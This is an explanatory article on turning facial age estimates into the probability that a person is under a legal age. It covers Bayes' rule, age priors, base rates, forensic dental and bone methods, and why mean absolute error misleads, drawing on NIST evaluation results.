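# From an apparent-age estimate to the probability that a person is under a legal age

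## Age estimates, legal ages and the probability a rule needs

Facial age estimation is the use of software to estimate a person's age, in years, from a photograph of their face. Shops, websites and public authorities are interested in it because many laws and house rules depend on age and nearly every phone has a camera. The software returns a number, such as 20, but applying the rules requires a yes-or-no answer to whether the person has reached a set age, such as 18.

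Suppose a website is closed to anyone under 18, and software estimates from a photograph that a visitor is 20. To decide whether to admit the visitor, the site's operator needs the probability that the visitor is under 18. The estimate alone doesn't give that probability, because the software sometimes returns 20 for a person of 16 and sometimes for a person of 25. The operator also needs to know how often the software returns 20 for people of each age, and how many people of each age visit the site. An estimate of 20 most likely belongs to an adult on a mortgage comparison site, where hardly any visitors are minors, but it may well belong to a child on a site that half the pupils at a school have heard about.

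The law refers to a person's chronological age, *a*, which is the time since birth. The age estimate is *â* (read "a-hat"). The legal age, *L*, is the age at which the rule changes, and a "minor" here means anyone below *L*, whether *L* is 18, 16 or 13.

### How an estimator works

A developer starts with a large collection of photographs and the age of the person in each. The software finds the face, scales it to a fixed size and passes the pixels through a neural network, a long chain of weighted sums. During training, the software compares the network's output for each photograph with the recorded age and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. When the differences stop shrinking, the developer freezes the weights, and the network can then be used to estimate ages from new photographs.

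*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report from a continuing test of age-estimation software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes age estimation from face recognition. Recognition compares two pictures to identify somebody, while age estimation needs only one, which the operator can delete afterwards.

*A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues, 2026) lists ten published networks, all of which return a single age in years. One of them, DEX, computes a weight for every age, with the weights adding up to one, and reports the weighted average. The same average of 20 can come from weights concentrated between 18 and 22 or spread between 13 and 30. Some programs instead return only a yes or no for a particular age limit.

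When a network returns a distribution over ages, the total weight below 18 gives the probability that a person is under 18 only if the distribution describes the person's actual age. In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) built a network with two outputs, a mean age and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean). Their 7,591 photographs had an average of 38 age guesses each from human onlookers, and they trained both outputs on those guesses. The standard deviation was about 4.2 years and stayed about the same however much of the training data they used, as expected if it reflects disagreement among the onlookers. So the weight that such a network places below 18 is roughly the share of onlookers who would guess that the person is under 18, a quantity that no minimum-age law refers to.

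### Apparent age and chronological age

A person's apparent age is how old they look to an observer or a program. Researchers often train models on apparent age because human annotators can supply it easily, as *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace* (2025) notes. Training on recorded dates of birth instead helps, though less than one might expect.

The network receives only pixels. If a 16-year-old and a 20-year-old look alike in their photographs, their inputs are nearly the same, so their estimates must be nearly the same too. Under the usual training objective, which penalises squared error, the best possible output for a photograph is the average chronological age of the people in the training collection who look like that. The network therefore approximates E[*a* | *x*], the expected age given the image *x*. Although the training labels are chronological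 ages, the estimate still describes appearance. An estimate of 20 means that people who look like this are 20 on average.

One long series of photographs suggests that a person can look consistently older than their chronological age, an error that a service could not remove by averaging estimates from several photographs. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators over 1,991 of the portraits, taken when he was between 20 and 43. The estimates varied from day to day, with a standard deviation of roughly two years even for the steadiest software. The software also put Kalina around five years above his age, and this gap often persisted across the whole series.

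More photographs will average out the jumps but not the offset, because every photograph shows Kalina looking older than he is. NIST found the same kind of jumps within a single phone video of a 58-year-old staff member, where the estimates moved by a few years between frames as he changed expression or took off his glasses. Kalina is only one man, and Hanaoka and colleagues don't know the cause of his offset. They leave open that the estimators respond to something in the picture outside the face.

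Medical research gives better evidence that lasting offsets are common. In *FaceAge* (2025), Bontempi and colleagues trained a network on 58,851 healthy people and then applied it to 6,196 patients with cancer. The patients looked older than their chronological age on average, and looking older was associated with worse survival. If the estimator's errors were pure noise, they would not have predicted survival. The gap between estimated and chronological age evidently carries information about the body, which is useful in medicine but a problem for a shopkeeper checking ages. *Why Some Women Look Young for Their Age*, a study of 102 pairs of Danish twins, attributes how old a woman looks about equally to genes and environment, neither of which changes between one photograph and the next.

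The twins were between 59 and 81, however, and most cancer patients are also much older than 18. According to Ganel and colleagues, the main visible change up to adulthood is in the shape of the face, as parts of the skull grow at different rates, and afterwards it is in the skin. A 17-year-old who looks 21 therefore probably does so for different reasons than a 60-year-old who looks 65. Teenagers very likely have lasting offsets as well, but only tests on teenagers can show how large they are.

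Part of the difference between apparent and real age can be corrected. According to Ganel and colleagues, both people and software tend to overestimate the ages of young adults by about four years on average and underestimate those of old adults by about five. An analyst who knows about such a tendency can subtract it. In an earlier experiment, *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression* (2019), Agustsson and colleagues successfully estimated real age by starting from apparent age and training a model on the remaining difference. An estimate may therefore be a good deal closer to a person's real age than a human onlooker's guess. No correction of this sort can remove the part of the difference that cannot be detected from the picture.

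### The challenge age

Because age estimates can be wrong, operators usually set a threshold above the legal age, called the challenge age, *T*. Anyone whose estimate is below *T* must prove their age in some other way, for example with an identity document, and everyone else goes through. Hanaoka and colleagues give 25 as a common choice for a legal age of 18. Under that policy, the visitor with an estimate of 20 must prove their age because the estimate is too close to 18 to rely on, not because anyone has concluded that the visitor is a minor.

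Such a policy can fail by letting a minor with an estimate at or above *T* through unchallenged, or by making an adult with an estimate below *T* face a check that the law did not require. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of minors who get through, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of adults who face the check. These names follow NIST, which uses "positive" to mean "passes as old enough". Some sources use it to mean "is a minor", which swaps the two names, so comparing figures from different sources requires checking which meaning each uses. For a given estimator, raising *T* lowers the FPR and raises the FNR.

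### Three questions with different answers

A low FPR does not guarantee that few of the people who pass are minors. Even if only 5% of minors pass, the share of minors among those who pass can be higher than 5%. People often confuse these two percentages, so an example follows. All the figures are invented.

One hundred minors and 900 adults visit the site. The challenge age is 25. Five of the minors and 600 of the adults get estimates of 25 or more and pass. Forty visitors get an estimate of 20, and 12 of them are minors. The site then becomes popular with teenagers, and the next thousand visitors are 500 minors and 500 adults. The software and the mix of ages within each group stay the same.

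| Question | In symbols | 100 minors, 900 adults | 500 minors, 500 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do minors pass? | P(*â* ≥ *T* given *a* < *L*) | 5 of 100, or 5% | 25 of 500, or 5% |
| What share of those who pass are minors? | P(*a* < *L* given *â* ≥ *T*) | 5 of 605, or 0.8% | 25 of 358, or 7% |
| How likely is a visitor with an estimate of 20 to be a minor? | P(*a* < *L* given *â* = 20) | 12 of 40, or 30% | 60 of 76, or 79% |

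The FPR is the share of minors who pass, and it is the same for both crowds because it is calculated from minors alone. The other two answers also depend on the base rate, which is the share of minors among the people being checked before anyone looks at an estimate. The base rate was 10% in the first crowd and 50% in the second. As a result, a visitor with an estimate of 20 is probably an adult in the first crowd but probably a minor in the second, even if the face and the software are the same.

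A laboratory test can therefore measure how often minors pass, but it cannot supply the other two answers, because they depend on who visits a particular site. Even the FPR depends on which minors are in the test, because a 17-year-old passes more easily than a 14-year-old. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore weight the FPR at each age by the number of people of that age and how likely they are to try to get in. They offer their weights as an illustration for local analysts to replace. This gives a more realistic estimate of how often minors pass, but the formula does not include adults, so it cannot give the share of minors among the people who pass.

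### Who needs which answer

A regulator who wants to know how well a check keeps minors out will look at the share of minors who pass it. A service that has to describe the audience it has let in, for example because it shows them adult advertising, needs the share of minors among those who pass. Anyone making a decision about a particular person needs the probability that this person is under the legal age.

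Many organisations are in that last position. Shops selling alcohol are the classic case. Online services have joined them as legislatures set minimum ages. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) mention examples such as Australia's limit of 16 for social media and the United Kingdom's limit of 18 for pornography. Companies that run AI chatbots with separate rules for minors have to work out which rules apply to each user. Some services, such as chat rooms for teenagers, instead have to keep adults out, so the dangerous error is admitting an adult who looks 16.

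Migration authorities may face the hardest version of this problem. When an asylum seeker without papers claims to be 17, officials must decide whether to treat the person as a child. National age statistics are of little use as a base rate because officials dispute only some claims, and the people whose claims they dispute are not a random sample of any population.

### From an estimate to a decision

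The route from an estimate to a decision has the same steps in all these settings:

estimate → error distribution → age prior → posterior probability → decision

The error distribution describes how the software's estimates scatter for people of each chronological age. For the visitor with an estimate of 20, it shows how often people of any given age, such as 15, 17 or 22, would get that estimate. Each of these frequencies is the likelihood of the estimate at that age, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the visitor is that age. If 17-year-olds get an estimate of 20 one time in ten, it does not follow that the visitor has a one-in-ten chance of being 17.

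Calculating that chance requires the age prior, which is the full distribution of ages among the people who come to be checked, before anyone sees an estimate. The base rate is the part of the prior below *L*. Multiplying the likelihood at each age by the prior at that age, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior distribution, the probability of each age given the estimate. Adding up the posterior for every age below 18 gives the probability that the visitor is a minor.

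The right decision at a given probability also depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a customer has a 30% probability of being under the legal age, a wine merchant can ask for a driving licence, which delays an adult by half a minute. If an asylum authority treats someone with the same probability as an adult, it may house a child among adult strangers.

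## Calculating the probability of being under age with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the age prior to give the posterior distribution. Its derivation is short and not specific to faces. The published examples below come from forensic doctors, who apply the same formula to X-rays and other scans of teeth and bones.

### Where the formula comes from

Consider all the visitors to a site who have a particular chronological age *a* and also get a particular estimate *â*. There are two ways to work out what share of all visitors they make up. One way starts from the age: take P(*a*), the share of visitors who are that age, and multiply it by P(*â* given *a*), the share of people of that age who get that estimate. The other way starts from the estimate: take P(*â*), the share of all visitors who get it, and multiply it by P(*a* given *â*), the share of those visitors who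 are aged *a*. Both products count the same people, so they must be equal:

P(*a* given *â*) × P(*â*) = P(*â* given *a*) × P(*a*)

Dividing both sides by P(*â*) gives Bayes' rule:

P(*a* given *â*) = P(*â* given *a*) × P(*a*) / P(*â*)

On the right, P(*â* given *a*) is the likelihood and P(*a*) is the age prior. The left side is the posterior probability of age *a*. Every visitor has some age, so P(*â*) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all ages and doesn't have to be measured separately.

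To get the probability that a visitor is a minor, split that sum at the legal age *L*:

*M* = the sum of P(*â* given *a*) × P(*a*) over all ages below *L*

*A* = the sum of P(*â* given *a*) × P(*a*) over all ages from *L* upwards

P(*a* < *L* given *â*) = *M* / (*M* + *A*)

If the software returns decimals, such as 20.3, the likelihood is a probability density (the height of the error curve at that point). The rest of the formula stays the same.

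Bayes' rule follows from the definition of probability, so any disagreement about a result must be about the inputs, which are the likelihood and the prior. A likelihood measured in a developer's tests applies to a site only if the software makes similar errors on the site's visitors, and the prior has to come from the site itself.

### A worked example

Suppose that the legal age is 18 and one visitor in ten is a minor. The minors are spread evenly over the whole ages from 13 to 17, and the adults over those from 18 to 47. The estimator is right on average at every age, and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 2.5 years of the person's age. Real errors fit a normal distribution less well, especially the large ones. The table shows how many of 100,000 such visitors get an estimate of 20.

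| Chronological age | Visitors (prior) | Share who get an estimate of 20 (likelihood) | Visitors with an estimate of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 14 | 2,000 | 0.9% | 18 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 2.2% | 43 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 4.4% | 89 |
| 17 | 2,000 | 7.8% | 155 |
| **All minors** | **10,000** | **3.1%** | **311** |
| 18 to 20 | 9,000 | 14.1% | 1,268 |
| 21 to 24 | 12,000 | 9.6% | 1,156 |
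| 25 to 27 | 9,000 | 1.1% | 101 |
| 28 to 47 | 60,000 | under 0.01% | 4 |
| **All adults** | **90,000** | **2.8%** | **2,529** |

Each number in the last column is the product of the two before it. For example, the bell curve for 17-year-olds implies that 7.8% of them get an estimate of 20, which is 155 of the 2,000. The two totals in the last column are *M* and *A*, counted per 100,000 visitors. Altogether 2,840 visitors get an estimate of 20, and 311 of them are minors, so the probability that such a visitor is under 18 is 311/2,840, or 11%.

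The same column can be used for other legal ages. For a limit of 16, the 67 visitors aged 13 to 15 are under age, and the probability of being under age is 2.4%. For a limit of 21, it is 56%. An operator who keeps the whole posterior distribution doesn't need a new calculation for each country or product.

### Why an estimate of 20 barely moves the probability

The face scan raises the probability that the visitor is a minor only from 10% to 11%. The reason for this small change is easier to see in odds, which are the probability of being a minor divided by the probability of being an adult. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9.

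The posterior odds are *M*/*A*. The base rate π is a common factor of every term in *M*, and 1 − π is a common factor of every term in *A*. Taking them out leaves

*M*/*A* = π/(1 − π) × P(*â* given a minor)/P(*â* given an adult)

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The top of the likelihood ratio is the likelihood averaged over the ages of the minors, and the bottom is the likelihood averaged over the ages of the adults. In the table these averages are 3.1% and 2.8%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1.1 to 9, which is 11%.

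Adults aged 18 to 22 get an estimate of 20 about 14% of the time, far more often than minors do. But only a sixth of the adults are that young. Two-thirds are 28 or older and almost never get an estimate of 20, so the rate for all adults is roughly the same as for minors. The estimate is strong evidence that the visitor is young, but this site has young visitors both above and below the age limit.

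Other estimates are more informative. The next table gives the likelihood ratio for five estimates and the resulting probability of being under 18 at three base rates, assuming the same age distribution within each group as before.

| Estimate | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 23% | 61% | 90% |
| 18 | 4.2 | 7.9% | 32% | 74% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.2% | 11% | 42.5% |
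| 22 | 0.22 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 13% |
| 25 | 0.0076 | 0.015% | 0.08% | 0.5% |

On the site with a base rate of 2%, a visitor the software estimates to be 16 is probably an adult. There are 49 adults for every minor, and enough of the 18- and 19-year-olds among them look 16 to outnumber the minors who do. An estimate of 25 divides the odds of being a minor by about 130, which leaves a small probability on all three sites. That bottom row is the least reliable because it depends on how often a 17-year-old looks 25. Errors that large are very rare under the bell curve, but a real estimator may make them more often.

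### The same base rate with different ages

With the odds form, an operator could try a shortcut. They would take the site's base rate of under-age users, expressed as odds, and multiply it by a likelihood ratio that the software's developer supplies for each age estimate. The result would be the odds that the person is under age, and nobody would need the full age prior.

The shortcut fails because the likelihood ratio has ages hidden inside it. Keep the software, the estimate of 20 and the base rate of 10%, and change only the ages within the two groups:

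| Minors | Adults | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 17 | 18 to 47 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 13 to 17 | 18 to 24 | 0.27 | 2.9% |
| all 17 | 18 to 47 | 2.8 | 23% |

The middle row might be a site for university students. All its adults are close to 20, so many more of them get that estimate and the few minors are lost among them. In the bottom row every minor is just below the limit, where looking 20 is common. The probability changes by a factor of eight between these two rows, with the same share of minors on both sites. A developer can't publish "the likelihood ratio of an estimate of 20" for minors against adults, because there isn't one until somebody says which minors and which adults. (There is one for two exact ages, such as 17 against 21.)

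Mostad, Schmeling and Tamsen (2021) examined this shortcut in *Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment*, for people whose age an authority disputes. It is attractive there because a caseworker can probably learn to judge how likely an applicant is to be an adult, whereas few could draw a curve showing how likely each possible age is.

Mostad and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 542 German volunteers aged 12 to 24, taken at a hospital in Münster. Examiners assigned each knee to one of five stages of development and each lower wisdom tooth, or third molar, to one of eight, giving 40 possible combinations. The researchers then estimated how likely each combination is at each age, separately for males and females. These curves serve the same purpose as the estimator's error distribution.

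They then made up twelve age priors in four sets of three. The priors within a set give the same probability of being an adult (30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) but have different shapes. The three priors in a set often lead to different conclusions for the same knee and tooth, which would not happen if prior odds were enough. One example is a male whose knee is one stage short of maturity and whose wisdom tooth has reached the final stage. With a 70% prior probability of being an adult, his posterior odds are 0.87 under a triangular prior running from 15 to 25, 1.03 under a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, and 1.44 under a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. He is probably a child under the first prior and probably an adult under the other two. Mostad and colleagues conclude that replacing the full prior with prior odds "cannot be recommended as a general method".

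The odds printed by Mostad and colleagues need some caution, because something in the calculation or its labelling appears to be wrong. A prior probability of 70% means that the odds of adulthood start at 2.33. In their model, the combination of a fully mature knee and a fully mature tooth becomes more likely with age, so finding it can only raise the odds. Yet their table gives lower odds, 1.74 and 2.13, under the two wider priors. The conclusion still holds, because it follows from the formula and the three sites above show the same effect without any medical data. The twelve priors cannot show how much the shape varies between real groups of applicants, since Mostad and colleagues chose them for illustration and call the list ad hoc.

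They propose a set of complete priors, from which a caseworker picks the one that suits the applicant's circumstances. The equivalent for a website is to find out how many of its users are minors, whether those minors are mostly 13 or mostly 17, and whether its adults are mostly students or pensioners.

### Published calculations from teeth and bones

Forensic pathologists in Sweden have a working tool that does this calculation. *A probability model for estimating age in young individuals* (Heldring, Rezaie and colleagues, 2024) describes the model behind it, which covers the legal ages of 15, 18 and 21. The model uses pooled data on about 27,000 people from 34 earlier studies. The measurement is a stage of development, which a doctor reads from an X-ray of the hand or wisdom tooth, an MRI scan of the knee or a CT scan of the collarbone. A regression gives the probability of each stage at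 each age, and Bayes' rule turns this into a probability of each age given the stage.

Heldring and colleagues chose a uniform prior, which makes every age between a lower and an upper limit equally probable beforehand, so that all the information would come from the data. For a wisdom tooth at stage D, the fourth of eight, the model gives a probability of about 70% for males and 65% for females that the person is below 15. When they tested the model on separate groups of people of known age, 30 to 40% of those at stage D were 15 or older, which agrees well with these probabilities. Over all stages, the wisdom-tooth model placed 93% of males and 87% of females on the correct side of 18. These percentages partly reflect easy cases, such as children of 8, because the test groups included people from 7 to 26.

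A uniform prior over age still needs limits, and these determine the prior probability of being a minor. For the wisdom tooth, the limits are 7 and 21 years, so 11 of the 14 years lie below 18 and the probability is 79%. For the knee, the limits are 15 and 21, which gives 50%. For the collarbone in males, they are 10 and 32, which gives 36%. Before anyone has seen a scan, the same young man therefore has a very different probability of being a minor depending on which body part the doctor examines.

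Heldring and colleagues stop the wisdom-tooth prior at the age by which half of people have reached the final stage, because a higher limit would increase the risk of mistaking children for adults. They also report that raising the limit hardly changes the probability of being under 18 when they combine tooth and hand evidence. This is to be expected for the stages before the final one, since hardly anyone aged 25 is still in them. The final stage, however, lasts for the rest of a person's life, so every extra year of adulthood in the prior raises the calculated probability that a person at that stage is an adult.

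The collarbone test suggests how a mismatched prior can affect results. Most of the 227 males in it came from a Swedish collection of people aged 17 to 24, in which only the 17-year-olds are minors, whereas the model's prior includes eight years of minors. The test counted a male as under 18 if the model gave that a probability above 35%. Only 32% of the males counted as under 18 were actually minors. Heldring and colleagues take the poor agreement at this age limit as a sign of lower precision. The shortage of minors in the test group probably explains much of it, because when a group has few minors, even a small share of misjudged adults can outnumber them.

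A smaller study shows the role of the prior clearly. In *Age prediction in sub-adults based on MRI segmentation*, Bjørk, Kvaal and colleagues (2023) scanned the wisdom teeth of 99 healthy volunteers and obtained usable images from 67 of them, aged 14 to 24. They measured how much of the tooth's volume was soft tissue and newly formed, unhardened dentine, a share that falls with age. They used a regression line to calculate the likelihood of each measurement at each age, and a uniform prior from 14 to 23, which implies a 44% base rate of being under age.

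Bjørk and colleagues then calculated the probability of being over 18 for four hypothetical measurements in males. The second column below shows the probability of being under 18, which is 100% minus their figure. The last column shows the same probability for a group in which only 10% are minors, calculated with the odds form of Bayes' rule and with ages still evenly spread on each side of 18.

| Soft share of the tooth's volume | Under 18, with the published prior (44% minors) | Under 18, with 10% minors |
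|---|---|---|
| 0.068 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.085 | 13% | 2% |
| 0.11 | 53% | 14% |
| 0.13 | 84% | 42% |

The results for females were similar. With 44% minors, the owner of the third tooth is slightly more likely to be a child than an adult. With 10% minors, even the owner of the least mature tooth is more likely to be an adult. The development of the tooth determined the lower limit, but Bjørk and colleagues write that the upper one "was a matter of choice" and that raising it makes the method more likely to classify a minor as an adult. They have not yet tested the model on people outside the study, and 22 males is a small sample for fitting a regression line.

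### Whether a method can do without a prior

Many people object to the prior because it lets facts about other people affect the conclusion about the person being assessed, and because somebody has to choose it. *Mixed cumulative probit*, a paper on statistical methods for age estimation, describes the choice of prior as challenging and debated. It may seem fairer to report the measurement result without a prior.

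A probability of being under 18 always depends on a prior. Mostad and Tamsen (2018), in *Error rates for unvalidated medical age assessment procedures*, point out that methods without a stated prior generally correspond to a particular "hidden" one. This may be the mix of ages in the study used to develop the method, or a uniform distribution over some range, such as 14 to 25.

The first of these enters unnoticed when somebody takes the probability directly from a test. Suppose a developer tests the estimator from the worked example on equal numbers of people at every age from 13 to 24 and finds that 16% of those with an estimate of 20 are under 18. Five of the twelve ages in the test are below 18, so 42% of the people tested were minors, and the 16% holds only for a group with the same mix of ages.

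The second can hide in a formula. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) describes a system that estimates age from a picture of the back of the hand. The network returns a mean age μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of being an adult is the part of the bell curve above 18:

P(adult) = 1 − Φ((18 − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. No age prior appears. With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the formula gives a 21% chance of being under 18, and it gives the same 21% on a mortgage site and on a site full of school pupils. If the bell curve describes how estimates scatter around a person's age, the formula amounts to Bayes' rule with all ages equally common beforehand. If the network instead learned the curve from the ages of the people in its training pictures, the prior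 is their mix of ages. Either way there is a prior, and the operator of a particular site had no part in choosing it.

A uniform prior may be the best available when nothing is known about the group. *Skeletal age-at-death estimation*, a study of an Indonesian population, uses one because there were no mortality data for the country, and describes such priors as typically "more conservative". In age checks, whether a uniform prior is conservative depends on its upper age limit and on which error one most wants to avoid. It favours classifying people as minors if it ends at 21 and as adults if it ends at 40.

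Researchers who work with skeletons have long argued about this. *A Fully Bayesian Approach to Adult Skeletal Age Estimation* describes the Rostock Manifesto, a statement of principles more than 20 years old, which calls for researchers to estimate the spread of ages in a population before they calculate the probability of any age for one skeleton. The paper acknowledges that this looks like a chicken-and-egg problem. Leaving the population out does not solve it, because the calculation still includes some spread of ages.

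A better way to avoid the prior is to report a likelihood ratio instead of a probability. In many areas of forensic science the expert reports only this ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* explains that the prior odds depend on all the other information in the case, which lies outside the expert's field. The Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee's *Biological evaluation methods* (2023) recommended that the British Home Office consider something similar for young asylum seekers. Suppose an applicant claims to be 17 and social workers think he is 21. A doctor establishes how mature his teeth and bones are, then divides the probability of finding that maturity at age 21 by the probability of finding it at age 17.

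This ratio needs no prior, because it compares two exact ages. In the worked example, an estimate of 20 is 1.9 times as likely for a person of 21 as for a person of 17, whatever the ages of the site's other visitors. By the standards of the Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee, this is weak support, since the committee reserves "strong" for ratios above 100 or below 1/100. But the ratio doesn't give the probability that the applicant is under 18. He might be 18 or 19, and the comparison includes neither age. To compare "under 18" with "18 or over", the doctor would have to average over the ages in each group, which requires a prior. The committee partly accepts this limit, since it wants doctors to assess whether the claimed age is possible, not whether the person is over 18. But it also says that the ratio expresses the balance of probabilities, which would be true only if 17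 and 21 were equally probable beforehand and no other age were possible.

For courts and authorities that may struggle with priors, Mostad and colleagues suggest reporting the share of people of each age who show the result in question. For a face estimate of 20, the report would give the likelihood column of the worked example (7.8% of 17-year-olds, 4.4% of 16-year-olds and so on). A developer can publish that column without knowing anything about a site's visitors.

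## Why mean absolute error does not give the chance of admitting a minor

Developers often summarise the accuracy of an age estimator in one number, the mean absolute error (MAE). A tester runs the software on *N* photographs of people of known age, measures how many years each estimate is from the person's chronological age, ignores the direction, and takes the average:

MAE = (1/*N*) × the sum of |*â* − *a*| over all *N* photographs

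An MAE of 2 years seems to make a challenge age of 25 very safe, because a 17-year-old would need an error four times that size to pass. Whether it is safe depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose three invented estimators each assess the same 100 people, all of whom have just turned 17:

| Estimator | Errors | MAE | Pass at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 100 estimates are 2 years off | 2 years | 0 |
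| B | 75 are exact, 25 are 8 years too high | 2 years | 25 |
| C | 75 are exact, 25 are 8 years too low | 2 years | 0 |

Estimators B and C differ only in the direction of their errors, which does not affect MAE. A and B differ in how evenly their errors are spread, which cannot be seen from an average. In a real test, MAE is also averaged over people of many ages, so it depends on how many people of each age the tester included.

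### NIST's continuing evaluation

The largest public test of age estimators is the one by NIST. Developers send in compiled software and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see. According to NIST, the test is open to developers worldwide and has no end date, but each developer must wait at least four months between submissions. The photographs come from four kinds of government work:

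| Source | Photographs | People | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications at US consulates in Mexico | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | Mostly live portraits, some photographs of prints |
| US police mugshots | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | Standard equipment, but only the year of birth is known |
| Applications at US immigration offices | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | Face-on, plain background, no glasses |
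| US border crossings | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | Webcam, turned heads, uneven light |

None of these people were trying to look older. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises, make-up, or sessions that let a person adjust their pose and try again. Most of the photographs were also taken in better conditions than someone using a phone in a dim bedroom would have.

Hanaoka and colleagues use MAE as their main measure of how well software estimates age, but they call it "not an appropriate metric" for deciding whether somebody is old enough, because it doesn't count how many estimates are far too high. In *FATE*, a slide presentation about the evaluation, Hanaoka (2025) calls MAE a "generic performance indicator" and recommends the false positive rate (FPR) at the chosen challenge age for this decision.

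### Similar averages, different results at 25

The August 2025 edition of NIST's report covers 33 algorithms. The table below gives results for seven of them on the immigration-office photographs. NIST names each algorithm by developer and version number, so cvut-003 comes from the Czech Technical University in Prague and idemia-002 from the French company Idemia. The last four columns show how many people of each age get an estimate of 25 or more. The third column shows what a bell curve with the same MAE would predict for 17-year-olds.

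| Algorithm | MAE, ages 18 to 24 | Predicted at 17 | Age 14 | Age 15 | Age 16 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 2.2 years | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| cvut-003 | 2.4 years | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| idemia-002 | 2.6 years | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| roc-001 | 3.2 years | 3.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 6.8% |
| neurotechnology-001 | 3.2 years | 3.1% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 12.0% | 16.9% |
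| neurotechnology-000 | 3.7 years | 5.3% | 20.0% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 35.3% |
| yoti-001 | 4.1 years | 7.2% | 1.8% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 11.0% |

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the person's age, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the MAE, or 3.0 years for cvut-003 and 3.3 years for idemia-002. The average 17-year-old is 17 and a half and must be overestimated by at least 7.5 years to pass. That is 2.5 standard deviations for cvut-003 and 2.3 for idemia-002, so roughly 1% or less should pass, and cvut-003 should be slightly safer. In NIST's test, however, cvut-003 passes 5.1% of 17-year-olds and idemia-002 passes 1.9%.

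Further down the table, two algorithms that both have an MAE of 3.2 years differ by a factor of 2.5 in the share of 17-year-olds they pass. yoti-001 has a larger MAE than neurotechnology-000 but passes less than a third as many 17-year-olds.

The algorithm idemia-002 also passes fewer minors than cvut-003 in the original mix of photographs NIST received, which is the mix used for the MAE. Among 14- to 17-year-olds in that mix, cvut-003 passes 0.8% of males and 2.9% of females, and idemia-002 passes 0.2% and 0.9%. The order of the two algorithms is therefore not due to the weighting of the rates by age, which are plain averages over twelve groups defined by sex and region of birth.

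A tendency to guess too high would not explain the 5.1% on its own. If the bell curve for cvut-003 shifts toward higher estimates, it must also become narrower to keep the MAE at 2.4 years, and no combination of shift and width puts more than about 1.1% of 17-year-olds at 25 or above. The errors must therefore be larger at age 17 than at ages 18 to 24, or large errors must be more common than in a bell curve.

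There is good evidence for the second explanation. At ages 18 to 24, cvut-003's median absolute error is 1.8 years, while a bell curve with the same MAE would have a median of 2.0. The standard deviation of its absolute errors is also higher, at 2.2 years instead of 1.8. So cvut-003 makes more small errors than the bell curve implies, and also more large ones, which bring the average up to the same MAE. With a threshold of 25, it passes 6.8% of 18-year-olds, while the bell curve predicts 1.5%, and the MAE includes errors on 18-year-olds.

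The difference between the two algorithms also depends on the challenge age. At a challenge age of 28, cvut-003 passes 0.9% of 17-year-olds and idemia-002 passes 0.7%. On this evidence, a service using that challenge age would have little reason to prefer either algorithm, though it would have to ask more adults for identification than it would with a lower one.

### The rise from 14 to 17

For every algorithm in the table, the FPR is higher at 17 than at 14. An algorithm must overestimate a 14-year-old's age by 11 years to reach 25, but a 17-year-old's by only 8, and errors of 8 years are more common. The rise is steepest for the algorithms with the fewest large errors. The FPR of regula-000 increases by a factor of 24, while that of neurotechnology-000, which is already 20% at age 14, less than doubles.

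With equal numbers of 14-, 15-, 16- and 17-year-olds, the FPR of regula-000 for minors is 1.0%. It is 2.4% if all the minors are 17, and 0.1% if all are 14. A developer who included ten-year-olds could report an even lower figure without changing the software.

### India's national identity system

A test in India shows that software with a moderate MAE can still have a high error rate at a particular age limit. In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026) describe software for Aadhaar, the national identity programme, where most of them work. Applicants sometimes give a false date of birth, for example to draw a pension early. The software estimates the applicant's age from the enrolment photograph and alerts a human operator if the estimate differs greatly from the stated age.

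On 283,515 test photographs, the MAE was 2.94 years. With 60 as the cut-off and no margin, the software estimated 21.4% of the people aged 60 or over to be younger than 60. (Athar and colleagues call this a false rejection. In the terms used here it is a false negative rate with *L* and *T* both at 60.)

The overall MAE is low partly because the test includes children. The average error was 0.75 years around age 5, about 2.1 years around 18 and 3.8 years around 60. The software also underestimated the ages of people 60 and over by 2.2 years on average, as estimators commonly do with older people.

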